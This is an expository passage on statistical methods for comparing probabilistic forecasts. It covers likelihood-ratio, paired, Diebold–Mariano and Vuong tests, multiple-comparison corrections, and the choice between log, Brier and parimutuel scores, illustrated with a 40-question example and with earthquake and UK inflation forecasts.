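Most of the gap forecast's deficit came from the high total number of earthquakes it predicted. With no earthquakes, its higher probabilities would have put it at least 14 units behind. To make up this deficit, the five earthquakes would have had to add nearly 3 units each on average, by occurring in zones where the gap forecast's odds were about 17 times those of the null. A large negative R therefore does not show whether the idea behind the forecast was wrong or only the rates Nishenko assigned. The results at lower magnitudes, where the totals agreed better, are stronger evidence against the idea.

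R also differs by 5 units between the two catalogs, a factor of about 150 in the likelihood ratio, although each catalog had five qualifying earthquakes. R depends only on which zones are filled, so the catalogs must have differed in which zones they showed as filled. With so few events, a discrepancy in one or two magnitudes or locations can change the ratio by a large factor without changing which forecast wins.

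Rong and colleagues rejected the gap forecast and kept the null hypothesis. But on the second catalog, Jackson's 1996 rule would have rejected both, since only 2.5% of the records simulated from the null had a higher R. Rong and colleagues attributed this high value to the null forecasting the earthquakes too well, because the filled zones had an average probability of 0.045 under the null, compared with 0.034 for all zones. That explanation seems backwards, because a high R means that the gap forecast did better against the null than expected if the null were true. The null was still far ahead, but by less than expected.

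### A consistency test in disguise

The sharp forecast's p-value is 0.042 in both the ratio test and the L-test. The two match because the even-odds forecast has a log-likelihood of −27.73 whatever the outcome, so R is always the sharp forecast's log-likelihood plus 27.73. Adding a constant to every possible value does not change how unusual the observed value is, so for the sharp forecast the two tests are equivalent in this example.

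Most pairs of forecasts overlap less completely, but the same objection applies. Rhoades and colleagues argue that the ratio test, too, only checks whether the data are consistent with a single model. Each half of the procedure assumes that one forecast is true and checks whether R is typical of it. The rival forecast helps define R, but the test never assesses whether that rival is better or worse. Brehmer and colleagues make the same point and say it explains why, in practice, ratio tests have indicated both that A is worse than B and that B is worse than A.

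The ratio test rejects the sharp forecast because its lead of 5.93 is well short of 14.7, the average lead it should have if its probabilities are right. It is rejected even though it is ahead of the other forecast. The test does not check whether R is reliably above or below zero, the value at which the two forecasts have done equally well, and that is what we need to know to decide which is better.

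The example shows that rejecting both forecasts can reveal little about which is better. The sharp forecast has the better expected score when the real chances are 80% and 20%, and the even-odds forecast does when they are 70% and 30%, but in both cases the most likely result is that the test rejects both. More data makes this worse, since with 400 questions and the same rate of misses, the test would reject both overwhelmingly.

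The ratio test can also give a clear verdict when the evidence is weak. If a third forecaster had said 80% and 20% in advance, the likelihood ratio between this forecast and the sharp one on the 40 questions would be only about 6 to 1. Yet the test rejects the sharp forecast, again with a p-value of 0.042, and does not reject the third, which has a p-value of 0.59. Someone who saw only these verdicts would think the outcomes separated these two forecasts better than they separated the sharp forecast from the even-odds one, where the ratio was 377 to 1.

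The ratio test is still useful as a consistency test. It can be much more powerful than the L-test because it uses the rival forecast to look for a particular kind of error. The L-test can never reject the even-odds forecast, but the ratio test rejects it with a p-value of 0.00009, because the events followed the sharp forecast's pattern far too closely for 40 coin tosses. To compare the two forecasts with each other, Rhoades and colleagues proposed a paired test whose null hypothesis is zero difference between them.

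### Reading the ratio directly

Another response to the objection is to keep the ratio and drop the simulations. The statistician Richard Royall defended the law of likelihood. Under this law, outcomes support A over B if A gave them the higher probability, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. On this view, the outcomes of the 40 questions support the sharp forecast over the even-odds forecast by a factor of 377, even though the lead should have been larger if the sharp forecast were true.

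*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) quotes Royall's remark that the ratio is exactly the factor by which an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses. Someone who initially thought the even-odds forecast was 1,000 times as likely as the sharp one to be true should still favor it after the 40 questions, but by less than 3 to 1.

Critics of the law object that it makes strong evidence too easy to find. Suppose someone shuffles a deck of cards, turns over the top one and finds the ace of diamonds. The probability of this card is 1/52 with a normal deck and 1 with a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds, so under the law, the card favors the trick deck by a factor of 52. But every other card would have supported some other trick deck just as strongly, so there will always seem to be strong evidence against a normal deck, even when the deck is normal. Royall answered that this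 objection confuses evidence with belief. The card favors the trick deck, but not by enough to overcome our good reasons for thinking such decks are rare.

The ratio is less likely to mislead if the forecasters commit to their forecasts before the events. If someone names the ace of diamonds before the draw, a normal deck has only a 1 in 52 chance of producing that misleading result. More generally, if B is true, the chance that the outcomes favor A by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, the same bound that limits an ignorant forecaster's chances against an informed rival. So if the even-odds forecast were true, the probability of a ratio of 377 or more in favor of the sharp forecast would be at most 0.3%, and it is actually 0.009%.

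This guarantee fails if neither forecast is true. If the real chances are 70% and 30%, the even-odds forecast has the better expected score. Yet after 40 questions, the sharp forecast will still be ahead 31% of the time, and it will lead by 377 to 1 or more 11% of the time.

The direct reading therefore suits someone who is confident that one of two fully specified forecasts is right. It also correctly shows which forecast gave this record more probability, even if neither forecast is right. Someone choosing between two imperfect forecasts for future use also needs a margin of error for the average difference in score, which the direct reading doesn't provide.

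### What the ratio test assumes

Both the formal test and the direct reading require forecasts that nobody has adjusted to fit the outcomes. A forecaster who waited until all 40 answers were known could give 100% to everything that happened and beat the even-odds forecast by about a trillion to 1. The rule also covers corrections made in good faith. *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) describes how the organizers of the California contest time-stamped every submission. When one team found errors in its forecasts and submitted corrected versions in November 2006, ten months into the contest, the organizers kept the old versions and set up separate groups in which the corrected forecasts competed with the others only on later earthquakes.

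A forecast may change during the test as long as the rules for updating it stay fixed. Aftershock models require such updates because the rates they forecast rise within hours of a large earthquake. Jackson suggests specifying the rules in advance and updating the forecast automatically from preliminary data.

*The forecasts must also cover the same events.* This takes work, since two teams may use different regions, depths, magnitude scales or catalogs. The California contest required every team to give expected numbers for the same grid of 0.1-degree cells and the same magnitude intervals. It excluded models that issued alarms or forecast the rupture of particular faults. Even then, some forecasts covered the whole region and one covered only 8% of it, so a fair comparison of two forecasts has to use the cells they share. The contest also separated forecasts of main shocks from forecasts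 that included aftershocks. In Kanto, Imoto and colleagues had to split and recombine the depth layers of one model before they could calculate R.

Neither forecast should give a probability of zero to an event that could happen, because a single occurrence would decide the whole comparison. The rules in *Earthquake likelihood model testing* required each model to assign a probability to any possible event in the test region.

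The hardest condition to meet is that the events be independent under the forecast. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if they are, and the simulations make the same assumption. Suppose the 40 questions were really 20 questions, each asked twice in different words. There would then be 4 misses in 20 instead of 8 in 40. R would fall by half to 2.97, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 377 to 19. The sharp forecast would now pass the test, because 4 or more misses in 20 have a probability of 0.13 if it is true. The test would still reject the even-odds forecast, with a p-value of 0.006.

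Aftershocks raise the same problem for earthquake forecasts. Jackson proposes either removing them from the catalog or building them into both forecasts. Using only large earthquakes also helps. Kagan (2009), in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, assumes independence for earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, on the grounds that dependent events make up only about a fifth of the activity at that size.

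Wrong assumptions about dependence distort the critical values more than the sign of R. Brehmer and colleagues prove that the true expected numbers get the best score on average under the Poisson formula, even when the counts are not Poisson. A forecast with better expected numbers by this measure will therefore tend to score better even if earthquakes cluster. But clustering makes R vary more from one period to the next than it does in the Poisson simulations, so the ratio test will reject true expected numbers more often than its stated 5%.

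## Testing for equal skill with paired scores

The null hypothesis of a paired test is that both forecasts would get the same average score in the long run. Unlike the ratio test, the paired test does not assume that either forecast is true. We score both forecasts on every event, subtract one score from the other, and check whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. Swapping the forecasts only changes the sign of the result, so the test can't reject both.

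Scoring the forecasts on the same events also makes the comparison more precise. An event that is hard to forecast tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared variation. The documentation for Past, a statistics program from the University of Oslo, notes that, in general, pairing increases a test's power by controlling for such nuisance factors.

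### Equal distance from the truth

With log scores, "equally good on average" has an exact meaning. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler distance, which Molchan used to compare observed and forecast shares of events. The distance from the true distribution f to a forecast g is

D(f, g) = E[ ln f(y) − ln g(y) ]

where y is the outcome and E is the average over outcomes drawn from f. It is the log score that a forecaster loses, on average, by stating g instead of the truth. The distance is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. (It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping f and g changes its value.)

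Now subtract A's distance from B's:

D(f, B) − D(f, A) = E[ ln A(y) − ln B(y) ]

The right-hand side no longer contains the true distribution, so we can estimate which forecast is closer to it using only the two sets of log scores. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, argue that this makes the log score a less arbitrary choice than it first appears.

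In the 40-question example, suppose the real chances are 80% and 20%. The sharp forecast (A) is 0.044 from the truth per question and the even-odds forecast (B) is 0.193 from it, so A's expected lead is 0.148 per question. If A favored the wrong outcome 26.8% of the time, both forecasts would be 0.112 from the truth, so they would be equally good even though both would be false.

### The paired t-test on the 40 questions

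The simplest paired test is Student's t-test on the differences:

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of events. For A's log-likelihood minus B's, the calculation is:

1. The difference is +0.588 on each of the 32 questions where A leaned the right way and −1.609 on each of its 8 misses.
2. The average is 0.148 per question.
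3. The standard deviation is 0.890, and dividing it by √40 gives a standard error of 0.141.
4. t is 0.148/0.141, or 1.05.

With 40 questions, t must be beyond ±2.02 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value is 0.30, and the 95% confidence interval for A's long-run lead runs from −0.14 to 0.43 per question. The test has not established that A is better, although A assigned the outcomes 377 times the probability that B did.

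The two results are consistent because the tests make different assumptions. The ratio of 377 to 1 is decisive for someone who knows that A's true miss rate is either 10% or 50%, because 8 misses in 40 are far more probable at 10%. The paired test allows any miss rate. A gains 0.588 on a correct lean and loses 1.609 on a miss, so it stays ahead in the long run only if its miss rate is below 0.588/(0.588 + 1.609), or 26.8%. It missed 20% of these questions, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 36%. If the true rate were exactly 26.8%, A would have a 22% chance of missing 8 or fewer.

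A's total lead is 5.93, with a standard error of 5.63. One standard error either side of that lead corresponds to likelihood ratios from 1.4 to about 105,000.

| A's misses out of 40 | Ratio test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Rejects B | A significantly better |
| 7 | Rejects B | No significant difference |
| **8** to 14 | Rejects both | No significant difference |
| 15 to 17 | Rejects A | No significant difference |
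| 18 to 40 | Rejects A | B significantly better |

"No significant difference" is not evidence of equal skill. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two groups of neural networks with a naive forecast of the S&P 500 share index that carries the latest value forward. Over 966 trading days, the naive forecast was slightly ahead of both groups, with test statistics of 1.15 and 1.35. The paper concludes that even with this many days, the test had too little power to show a difference. If one of our two forecasts has to be chosen today, A is still the better choice, since it has the better record and nothing in the test favors B.

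### How many questions would be enough

If A kept missing one question in five, t would reach 1.96, the usual threshold for large samples, at about 135 questions. That is not a safe number to plan for. With 135 new questions, chance alone would put t below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result we need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d̄²

which comes to about 275 questions. With 40, the chance is only 29%. The number depends very strongly on how far the true miss rate is from 26.8%.

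| A's true miss rate | Expected lead per question | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A by 0.368 | 25 |
| 15% | A by 0.258 | 72 |
| 20% | A by 0.148 | 275 |
| 25% | A by 0.038 | 4,800 |
| 30% | B by 0.071 | 1,560 |

The test's ability to detect a difference in skill depends on the spread of the score differences as well as the size of the lead. Mitchell and Hall simulated samples of 50 outcomes, each the sum of two variables and some noise, with two forecasters who each knew only one of the variables. When one variable had no effect, so that one forecaster was exactly right, the better forecast had an expected lead of 0.50 and the test detected it 91% of the time. When both variables mattered and both forecasters were badly wrong, the expected lead was almost the same, at 0.48, but the test detected a difference only 30% of the time.

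### When misses are rare

The t-test assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when one forecast wins by a little on most events and loses by a lot on a few. Suppose one forecaster gives 99% to each of 40 events and another gives 95%, and the true chance is 96%. The second forecaster is better, but there is a 20% chance that all 40 events happen. The first forecaster then wins on every event by the same small amount, so the standard deviation is zero and t is infinite in favor of the worse forecast.

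In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) analyzes this problem for prediction intervals. When the outcome falls inside both forecasters' intervals, the difference in their scores is just the difference in the intervals' widths, which is known beforehand. Only the misses carry information, so the number of misses is the effective sample size. A 250-day test of forecasts at the 97.5% level contains about six misses. Coelho proves that when misses are scarce, the usual test tends to favor the less cautious forecaster, whichever is better. In 250-day windows for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results in favor of the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favor of the more cautious model.

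The 40-question example has a mild form of the problem. If A's true miss rate were 26.8%, so that the forecasts were equally good, the t-test would wrongly favor A 6.1% of the time and B 1.0% of the time, when each figure should be 2.5%. Coelho finds that the usual small-sample corrections don't remove the bias, but that a bootstrap largely does. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed differences, recalculates t for each, and takes the critical values from those t values instead of from a standard table.

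### Ranks and signs

Two older tests are less sensitive to a few large differences. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. A's 32 small gains share ranks 1 to 32, for a total of 528. Its 8 large losses share ranks 33 to 40, for a total of 292. If the differences were symmetric around zero, each total would average 410. After an adjustment for ties, 528 is 1.70 standard deviations above that average, and the p-value is 0.09.

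The sign test ignores the size of the score differences. A beat B on 32 of the 40 questions, and a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.02% of the time (p = 0.0002).

The three tests use the same 40 differences but give p-values of 0.30, 0.09 and 0.0002 because their null hypotheses are different. This is easiest to see from the miss rate at which A and B would count as equal under each test.

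| Test | What it compares | Break-even miss rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Average scores | 26.8% |
| Signed-rank test | How often the sum of two randomly chosen differences is positive or negative | 29.3% |
| Sign test | How often each forecast wins | 50% |

The sign test's tiny p-value is good evidence that A's probabilities carry information about which events are likely, but not that they are better to use than B's. If A missed 40% of the time, it would still beat B on most questions, and with a long enough record the sign test would overwhelmingly favor A. Yet A's average score per question would be 0.29 log units worse than B's. The signed-rank test comes closer to comparing averages, but if A had given 99.9% instead of 90%, its misses would have lowered its score far more and their ranks would have been the same. Of the three tests, the t-test is the relevant one for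 choosing a forecast by its average score.

### The T-test and W-test for earthquakes

Since almost all the bins in an earthquake forecast are empty, Rhoades and colleagues treated the earthquakes as the units of their paired test. Its statistic is the information gain per earthquake:

I = (1/N) Σ [ ln λA(i) − ln λB(i) ] − (ΛA − ΛB)/N

N is the number of observed earthquakes, λA(i) is the number A expected in the bin where earthquake i occurred, and ΛA is the total A expected. The whole expression is the R of the ratio test divided by N. The last term corrects for overall rates. *A prospective earthquake forecast experiment in the western Pacific* (Eberhard, Zechar and Wiemer, 2012) points out that without this term, a forecast with very high rates everywhere would always seem superior.

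The T-test divides I by s/√N, where s² is the sample variance of the N log ratios:

s² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1), with xᵢ = ln λA(i) − ln λB(i)

The test compares the result, T, with a t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. In the earlier example with four earthquakes, three in the north and one in the south, I is 0.39/4, or 0.097. The log ratios are 0.693 three times and −0.693 once, so s is 0.693 and the standard error is 0.347. T is 0.28 here, but it would have to exceed 3.18 to be significant.

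The test assumes that the log ratios are independent and normally distributed. Rhoades and colleagues describe it as approximate and say it becomes more reliable as the number of earthquakes grows. Their W-test applies the signed-rank procedure to the same gains, after giving each earthquake an equal share of the rate correction. It assumes that the gains are symmetric around their median, but not that they are normal. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations* (2019) uses both tests, the T-test for the mean gain and the W-test for the median.

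The T-test and W-test can disagree sharply. Eberhard and colleagues compared two models on 207 earthquakes in the western Pacific in 2009 and 2010. TripleS, a simple model that smooths the map of past earthquakes, had an average gain of 0.124 per earthquake over a more elaborate model of earthquake clustering. The T-test's p-value was 0.146 and the W-test's was 0.00001. TripleS's lead was spread over many earthquakes, but one earthquake struck a cell where its forecast rate was one in ten billion. A model that forecast the average rate for the region would have gained about 17 log units over TripleS on that earthquake alone. One such value inflates the variance in the T-test but barely affects the W-test.

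Eberhard and colleagues recommend running both tests. Here, the two results together suggest that the model is good but has a fixable flaw, because its lowest rates are too low. They also warn that the W-test drops any earthquake that has the same rate in both forecasts, so if two models agree almost everywhere, a few small differences can look significant.

### An error in the T-test's variance

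Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models*, found a more basic problem with the T-test. Its variance reflects only how the log ratios differ among the earthquakes that happened, and leaves out the empty bins and the uncertainty in the number of earthquakes. The information gain itself is a sound measure.

An extreme case shows the error. Suppose A expects exactly twice as many earthquakes as B in every bin, for totals of 20 and 10, and 15 occur. A's log-likelihood lead is 15 ln 2 − 10 = 0.40, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 to 1. But the log ratio is ln 2 for every earthquake, so s is zero and T is infinite.

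Brehmer and colleagues measured the effect with two forecasts of equal skill. Each day, a simulated coin toss decided which of two Italian models supplied the first forecast, and the other model supplied the second. At the 10% level, the T-test rejected equal skill in 46.5% of 400 repetitions. Overlap between the seven-day forecast periods might have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test with only Monday forecasts, and the rejection rate was 53%. They recommend keeping the information gain but replacing the T-test with the Diebold–Mariano test, whose p-values in the same experiment were nearly uniform, as they should be when the forecasts have equal skill.

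### Scores that depend on one another

An ordinary t-test assumes that the differences are independent. In the earlier case of 20 questions asked twice, the average difference is still 0.148, but the correct standard error is 0.202 and t is 0.74. Forecasts made over time often overlap in a less obvious way. If a forecaster predicts inflation a year ahead every quarter, several forecasts will be outstanding when an oil shock occurs, and all of them will be wrong for the same reason.

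Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test allows for this. Its statistic is

DM = d̄ / √( [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γL)] / T )

where T is now the number of forecast dates, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is their covariance with the differences k dates earlier. Positive covariances widen the standard error. If successive differences have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically, the variance of the average triples, and 120 dates are worth only 40 independent ones. The test works with any score, and it requires that the dependence die out and that the average difference not drift over time.

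The user chooses L, the longest lag. For forecasts h steps ahead, the natural choice is h − 1, because forecasts made further apart than that don't overlap. Brehmer and colleagues used six days for their seven-day forecasts. *Dynamic conditional density network of wind vectors* (2026) uses 14 days, since forecasts issued within 14 days of each other cover some of the same period. Estimated covariances are noisy and can add up to a negative variance, so many economists use the Newey–West method, which gives longer lags less weight.

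In small samples the test rejects too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's correction multiplies the statistic by

√( [T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T] / T )

and uses a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, applies it because few outcomes are available for forecasts twelve months ahead. With 40 one-step forecasts and no lags, the correction turns a DM statistic of 1.07 into 1.05, which is exactly the paired t.

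Events on the same date can also depend on one another. The wind study averages the score differences over all sites and lead times for each starting date, and Brehmer and colleagues add up the scores of all 8,993 map cells for each day. The test then has one number per date, and dependence between places no longer matters. This can change the test statistic a lot. For two of the Italian models, LM and FCM, it was 11.4 in the T-test and 1.56 in the Diebold–Mariano test. Similarly, the score differences for a set of questions about one election can be averaged and counted as one observation.

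### Estimated parameters and nested models

The sharp and even-odds forecasters fixed their probabilities in advance. Statistical models usually have parameters that must be estimated from data, and estimating them changes which test is valid.

Vuong's 1989 test compares two models fitted to the same n independent observations. The null hypothesis is that the best versions of the two models are equally far from the truth in Kullback–Leibler distance. The statistic is the difference in total log-likelihood, usually with a penalty for extra parameters, divided by √n times the standard deviation of the per-observation differences. If neither model has fitted parameters, the test is nearly the paired t-test.

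The test is not valid for nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. Take a model that gives the likelier side of each of the 40 questions a chance c and estimates c from the answers. The even-odds forecast is the special case where c is 50%. The fitted value is 80%, with a log-likelihood of −20.02. The fitted model cannot score below the even-odds forecast's −27.73, because 50% was one of its options. If the true c were 50%, the estimate would approach 50% as questions accumulated, and the two models' scores would become identical. Both the average difference and its standard deviation would shrink toward zero, and their ratio would not follow a normal distribution. The right test here is the classical likelihood-ratio test, which compares twice the gain in log-likelihood, 15.4, with a chi-squared distribution and gives a p-value below 0.0001. Like the sign test, it shows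 that A's leans contain information, but not whether 90% was the right level of confidence.

Testing on new data removes the advantage of hindsight, but it puts models with more parameters at a disadvantage. Estimating a useless extra parameter lowers a model's total log score by about half a log unit, on average, over a new sample as large as the one used for estimation. A larger model can therefore score worse than a smaller one even if it is closer to the truth at its best parameter values, so a researcher has to decide whether to compare the models with their estimated parameters or with the best possible ones.

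West's 1996 method compares the models at their best parameter values and adjusts the standard error to account for estimating those values. Giacomini and White's 2006 test compares the forecasts as people would have issued them, including estimation errors. It requires the forecaster to use a limited amount of past data, such as the latest ten years, so that these errors never disappear. The difference between two nested models then doesn't shrink to zero, and the test remains valid for them.

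Giacomini and White's test also has a conditional version, which checks whether information available today predicts which forecast will do better next. One model may score better in calm periods and the other in turbulent ones. Their average scores could then be equal, yet a user who knew the current kind of period would clearly prefer one of them.

Amisano and Giacomini's 2007 test applies the same approach to the log scores of density forecasts, which give a full probability distribution for a quantity. Users can give more weight to the outcomes that matter most to them, such as large losses. Later work showed that this weighting can give a wrong forecast a better average score than the true distribution, so the unweighted version is safer.

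| Test | Use it for | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Fixed forecasts of independent events | Enough events, including misses |
| Vuong | Two models fitted to the same independent data | Models not nested |
| Diebold–Mariano | Forecasts over time, with any score | Dependence dies out; estimation error is negligible |
| Amisano–Giacomini | Density forecasts from re-estimated models | Limited estimation window |
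| Giacomini–White | Forecasting methods, nested or not | Limited estimation window |

### Two forecasts of British inflation

Mitchell and Hall applied a test of this kind to two forecasts of UK inflation. The Bank of England publishes a "fan chart" that gives a probability distribution for future inflation. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a research institute in London, publishes its own. Mitchell and Hall compared 42 quarterly forecasts from each, made between 1993 and 2003 for inflation about a year ahead. They used Newey–West standard errors because the forecasts overlapped.

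The Bank's central forecasts were closer to the outcomes, with a root-mean-square error of 0.53 percentage points against NIESR's 0.83. But the Diebold–Mariano statistic for squared errors was only 1.19, so this difference was not significant. The comparison of the full distributions was much clearer. The Bank's average log score was −0.83 and NIESR's was −1.57 (higher is better), and the test statistic was 10.01, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's correction would reduce to about 8.9.

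Much of NIESR's deficit came from its estimate of uncertainty. Until 2002 it based the width of its distribution on its forecast errors since 1982. Inflation had become far steadier after the early 1990s, so the distribution was too wide. Mitchell and Hall revised the forecasts, keeping the central forecasts but basing the width on the latest 20 quarters of errors, using only data available at the time. The revised forecasts had an average log score of −1.21.

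Mitchell and Hall report that the revised NIESR forecast was significantly better than the Bank's, with a statistic of 4.55. That conclusion is doubtful, because the Bank's average log score of −0.83 is still 0.38 higher, which by the identity given earlier means that its Kullback–Leibler distance is 0.38 smaller. Their estimates of the distances, 0.33 for the Bank and 0.20 for the revised NIESR forecast, rank the two the other way. They calculated these from the forecasts' transformed values, by measuring departures from the mean, variance and independence that a true forecast would produce. An estimate of this kind is a consistency check. The revised NIESR forecast passed (a p-value of 0.44 for the mean and variance) because it had about the right width for its large errors, and the Bank's forecast failed (0.003). The Bank's forecast still put more probability on the inflation that followed,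 so someone choosing between the two should have preferred it.

The last comparison tested the Bank's judgment about whether inflation was more likely to be higher or lower than expected. The Bank expressed this judgment by skewing the fan. Mitchell and Hall replaced the skewed distributions with symmetric ones. The average log score was the same to two decimal places and the test statistic was 0.37, so there was no evidence in the 42 forecasts that the skew had helped.

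### Comparing many pairs

A contest with 27 models has 351 pairs. If all the models were equally good, tests at the 0.05 level would still produce about 18 significant differences. Werner and colleagues raised the same concern about the growing number of consistency tests.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method uses that threshold only for the smallest p-value, then divides by one fewer for each successive p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold. It is never less powerful than Bonferroni. Both methods keep the chance of any false finding at or below the chosen level, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

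Brehmer and colleagues' evaluation compares five models, which gives ten pairs. Seven of the ten Diebold–Mariano results are significant at the 10% level when taken one at a time. Five remain significant after Holm's correction and three after Bonferroni's, which is stricter. Those three results all favor another model over LG, so after Bonferroni's correction there is evidence that LG is worse than three of the other models, but not evidence of which model is best.

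Finding the best model may not require comparing every pair. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the Diebold–Mariano test for two models and the model confidence set, a method by Hansen and colleagues, for more than two. The method starts with every model and tests whether all are equally good. If the test rejects this, the method removes the worst performer and repeats the test on the rest. When the test no longer rejects, the remaining set contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. With little data, the set may contain nearly every model. White's "reality check" tests whether any of several models beats an established benchmark. It uses a bootstrap to find how large a lead the best of them would show by luck if none were really better than the benchmark.

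With a Bonferroni correction for 351 comparisons, we would need about 760 questions instead of 275 to detect the sharp forecast's lead with 80% power. If the organizers named the even-odds forecast as the reference before the contest and compared the other 26 models only with it, we would need about 545.

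## Choosing the score, and testing while outcomes are still coming in

The sharp forecast (A) beats the even-odds forecast (B) on the Brier score as well as on the log score. Its average squared error over the 40 questions is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for B. But the two scores can favor different forecasts if A is more extreme. The table shows what would have happened if A had been more confident but had leaned the same way on every question, with the same 8 misses.

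| Stated chances | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the even-odds forecast) | −27.73 | 0.250 |
| 90% and 10% (the sharp forecast) | −21.79 | 0.170 |
| 99% and 1% | −37.16 | 0.196 |
| 100% and 0% | minus infinity | 0.200 |

With forecasts of 99% and 1%, A would lose to B by 9.4 on the log score and still win on the Brier score. Even a forecaster who claimed certainty on every question would beat B on the Brier score. The two scores can disagree, although both are proper, because neither forecast is true.

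### What each score penalizes

The Brier score limits the penalty on a single question, because the squared error can't exceed 1. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.81, and a forecast of 99% gets only slightly more, 0.98. The log score's penalty has no upper limit. It is 2.30 for a forecast of 90%, 4.61 for 99% and 6.91 for 99.9%.

The difference between the Brier and log scores matters most for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Brier score depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, while the log score depends on relative differences. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000. A forecast of zero then gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2 in 1,000. A forecast of 1 in 1,000,000 also gets a better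 expected Brier score than a forecast of 4 in 1,000, even though it is too low by a factor of a thousand and the other is too high by only a factor of four. The log score reverses both rankings. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

The choice of score can also be put in terms of decisions. Suppose someone takes a precaution whenever the forecast probability is above a threshold θ, and loses θ on a false alarm and 1 − θ on an event they didn't prepare for. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use the fact that, under mild conditions, every proper score for yes/no events is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score's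 weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%.

On the 40 questions, someone who relied on the 99% forecast would have had 4 false alarms and 4 unprepared events, for a total cost of 4 at any threshold θ between 1% and 99%. Someone who relied on the even-odds forecast would have always taken the precaution if their threshold was below 50%, for a total cost of 20θ, and otherwise never taken it, for a total cost of 20(1 − θ). The 99% forecast is better for thresholds between 20% and 80%, and the even-odds forecast is better for more extreme ones. For a user who acts on a 5% risk, the total cost would have been 4 with the 99% forecast and 1 with the even-odds forecast.

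A plot of these losses against the threshold is called a Murphy diagram. If one forecast has the lower loss at every threshold, it is better under every proper score. If the lines cross, as they do here, which forecast is better depends on the score, so whoever runs the comparison should name the score before seeing the outcomes.

### Zero probabilities

A common way to avoid infinite log scores is to replace very small probabilities with a minimum value before taking the logarithm. Choe and Ramdas (2021) note in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that this makes the score improper.

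Suppose the minimum is 1% and the true chance of an event is 0.5%. If the event happens, forecasts of 0.5% and 0% both score ln 0.01. If it doesn't, the 0.5% forecast scores ln 0.995 and the 0% forecast scores ln 1, which is higher. A forecaster therefore gets a better expected score by saying 0%. Changing the forecast itself to 1%, so that the probability of the event not happening becomes 99%, removes this incentive. The score is then proper, but it treats all forecasts below 1% as the same.

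Extremely small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. Zechar and Zhuang (2014), in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, discuss a forecast that gives very high probabilities to 99 of 100 earthquakes and an extraordinarily small one to the last. A rival gives intermediate probabilities to all 100. The likelihood ratio can favor the rival, which they find "intuitively unsatisfying". But the last probability has to be tiny. For example, if the first forecast gives 90% to each of the 99 earthquakes and the rival gives 50% to all 100, the rival wins only if the first forecast gives the last earthquake less than about 3 chances in 10²⁶. Someone who had relied on that probability might well think the log score's heavy penalty is justified.

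### The parimutuel gambling score

Zechar and Zhuang proposed a score that no single earthquake can dominate. In parimutuel betting, the winners share the pot. Each forecaster bets one unit on every map cell and divides it between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to their probabilities. With k forecasters, the net return of forecaster j is

k pⱼ / (p₁ + … + pₖ) − 1

where each p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Nobody can lose more than one unit per cell or win more than k − 1. The method also needs no reference model, and forecasters can sit out cells for which they have no forecast.

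Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is proper with two forecasters. On any one question, the forecaster with the better expected Brier score has the higher expected return. The score isn't proper with three or more forecasters, and the 40 questions show how it can go wrong. Suppose a third forecaster had said 80% and 20% in advance, exactly the frequencies that occurred.

| Forecast | Log-likelihood | Brier score | Parimutuel total |
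|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | −21.79 | 0.170 | **+2.27** |
| 80% and 20% | **−20.02** | **0.160** | +0.91 |
| 50% | −27.73 | 0.250 | −3.18 |

The overconfident forecaster wins the most. The even-odds forecast pulls the average forecast for the more likely outcome down to 73%, below the 80% frequency, so betting above the average is profitable, and betting further above it is more profitable. Without the even-odds forecaster, the 80% forecast would have beaten the 90% one by 0.78 to −0.78, so adding a poor forecast changes which of the other two is ahead.

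If a forecast p competes with the true probability p\* and the average of all the forecasts is p̄, the expected score of p minus that of p\* has the same sign as (p − p\*)(p\* − p̄). When most earthquake forecasts are too high, a forecast that is too low therefore has a higher expected score than the true probability. The range of false forecasts that can beat the truth grows with the number of competitors.

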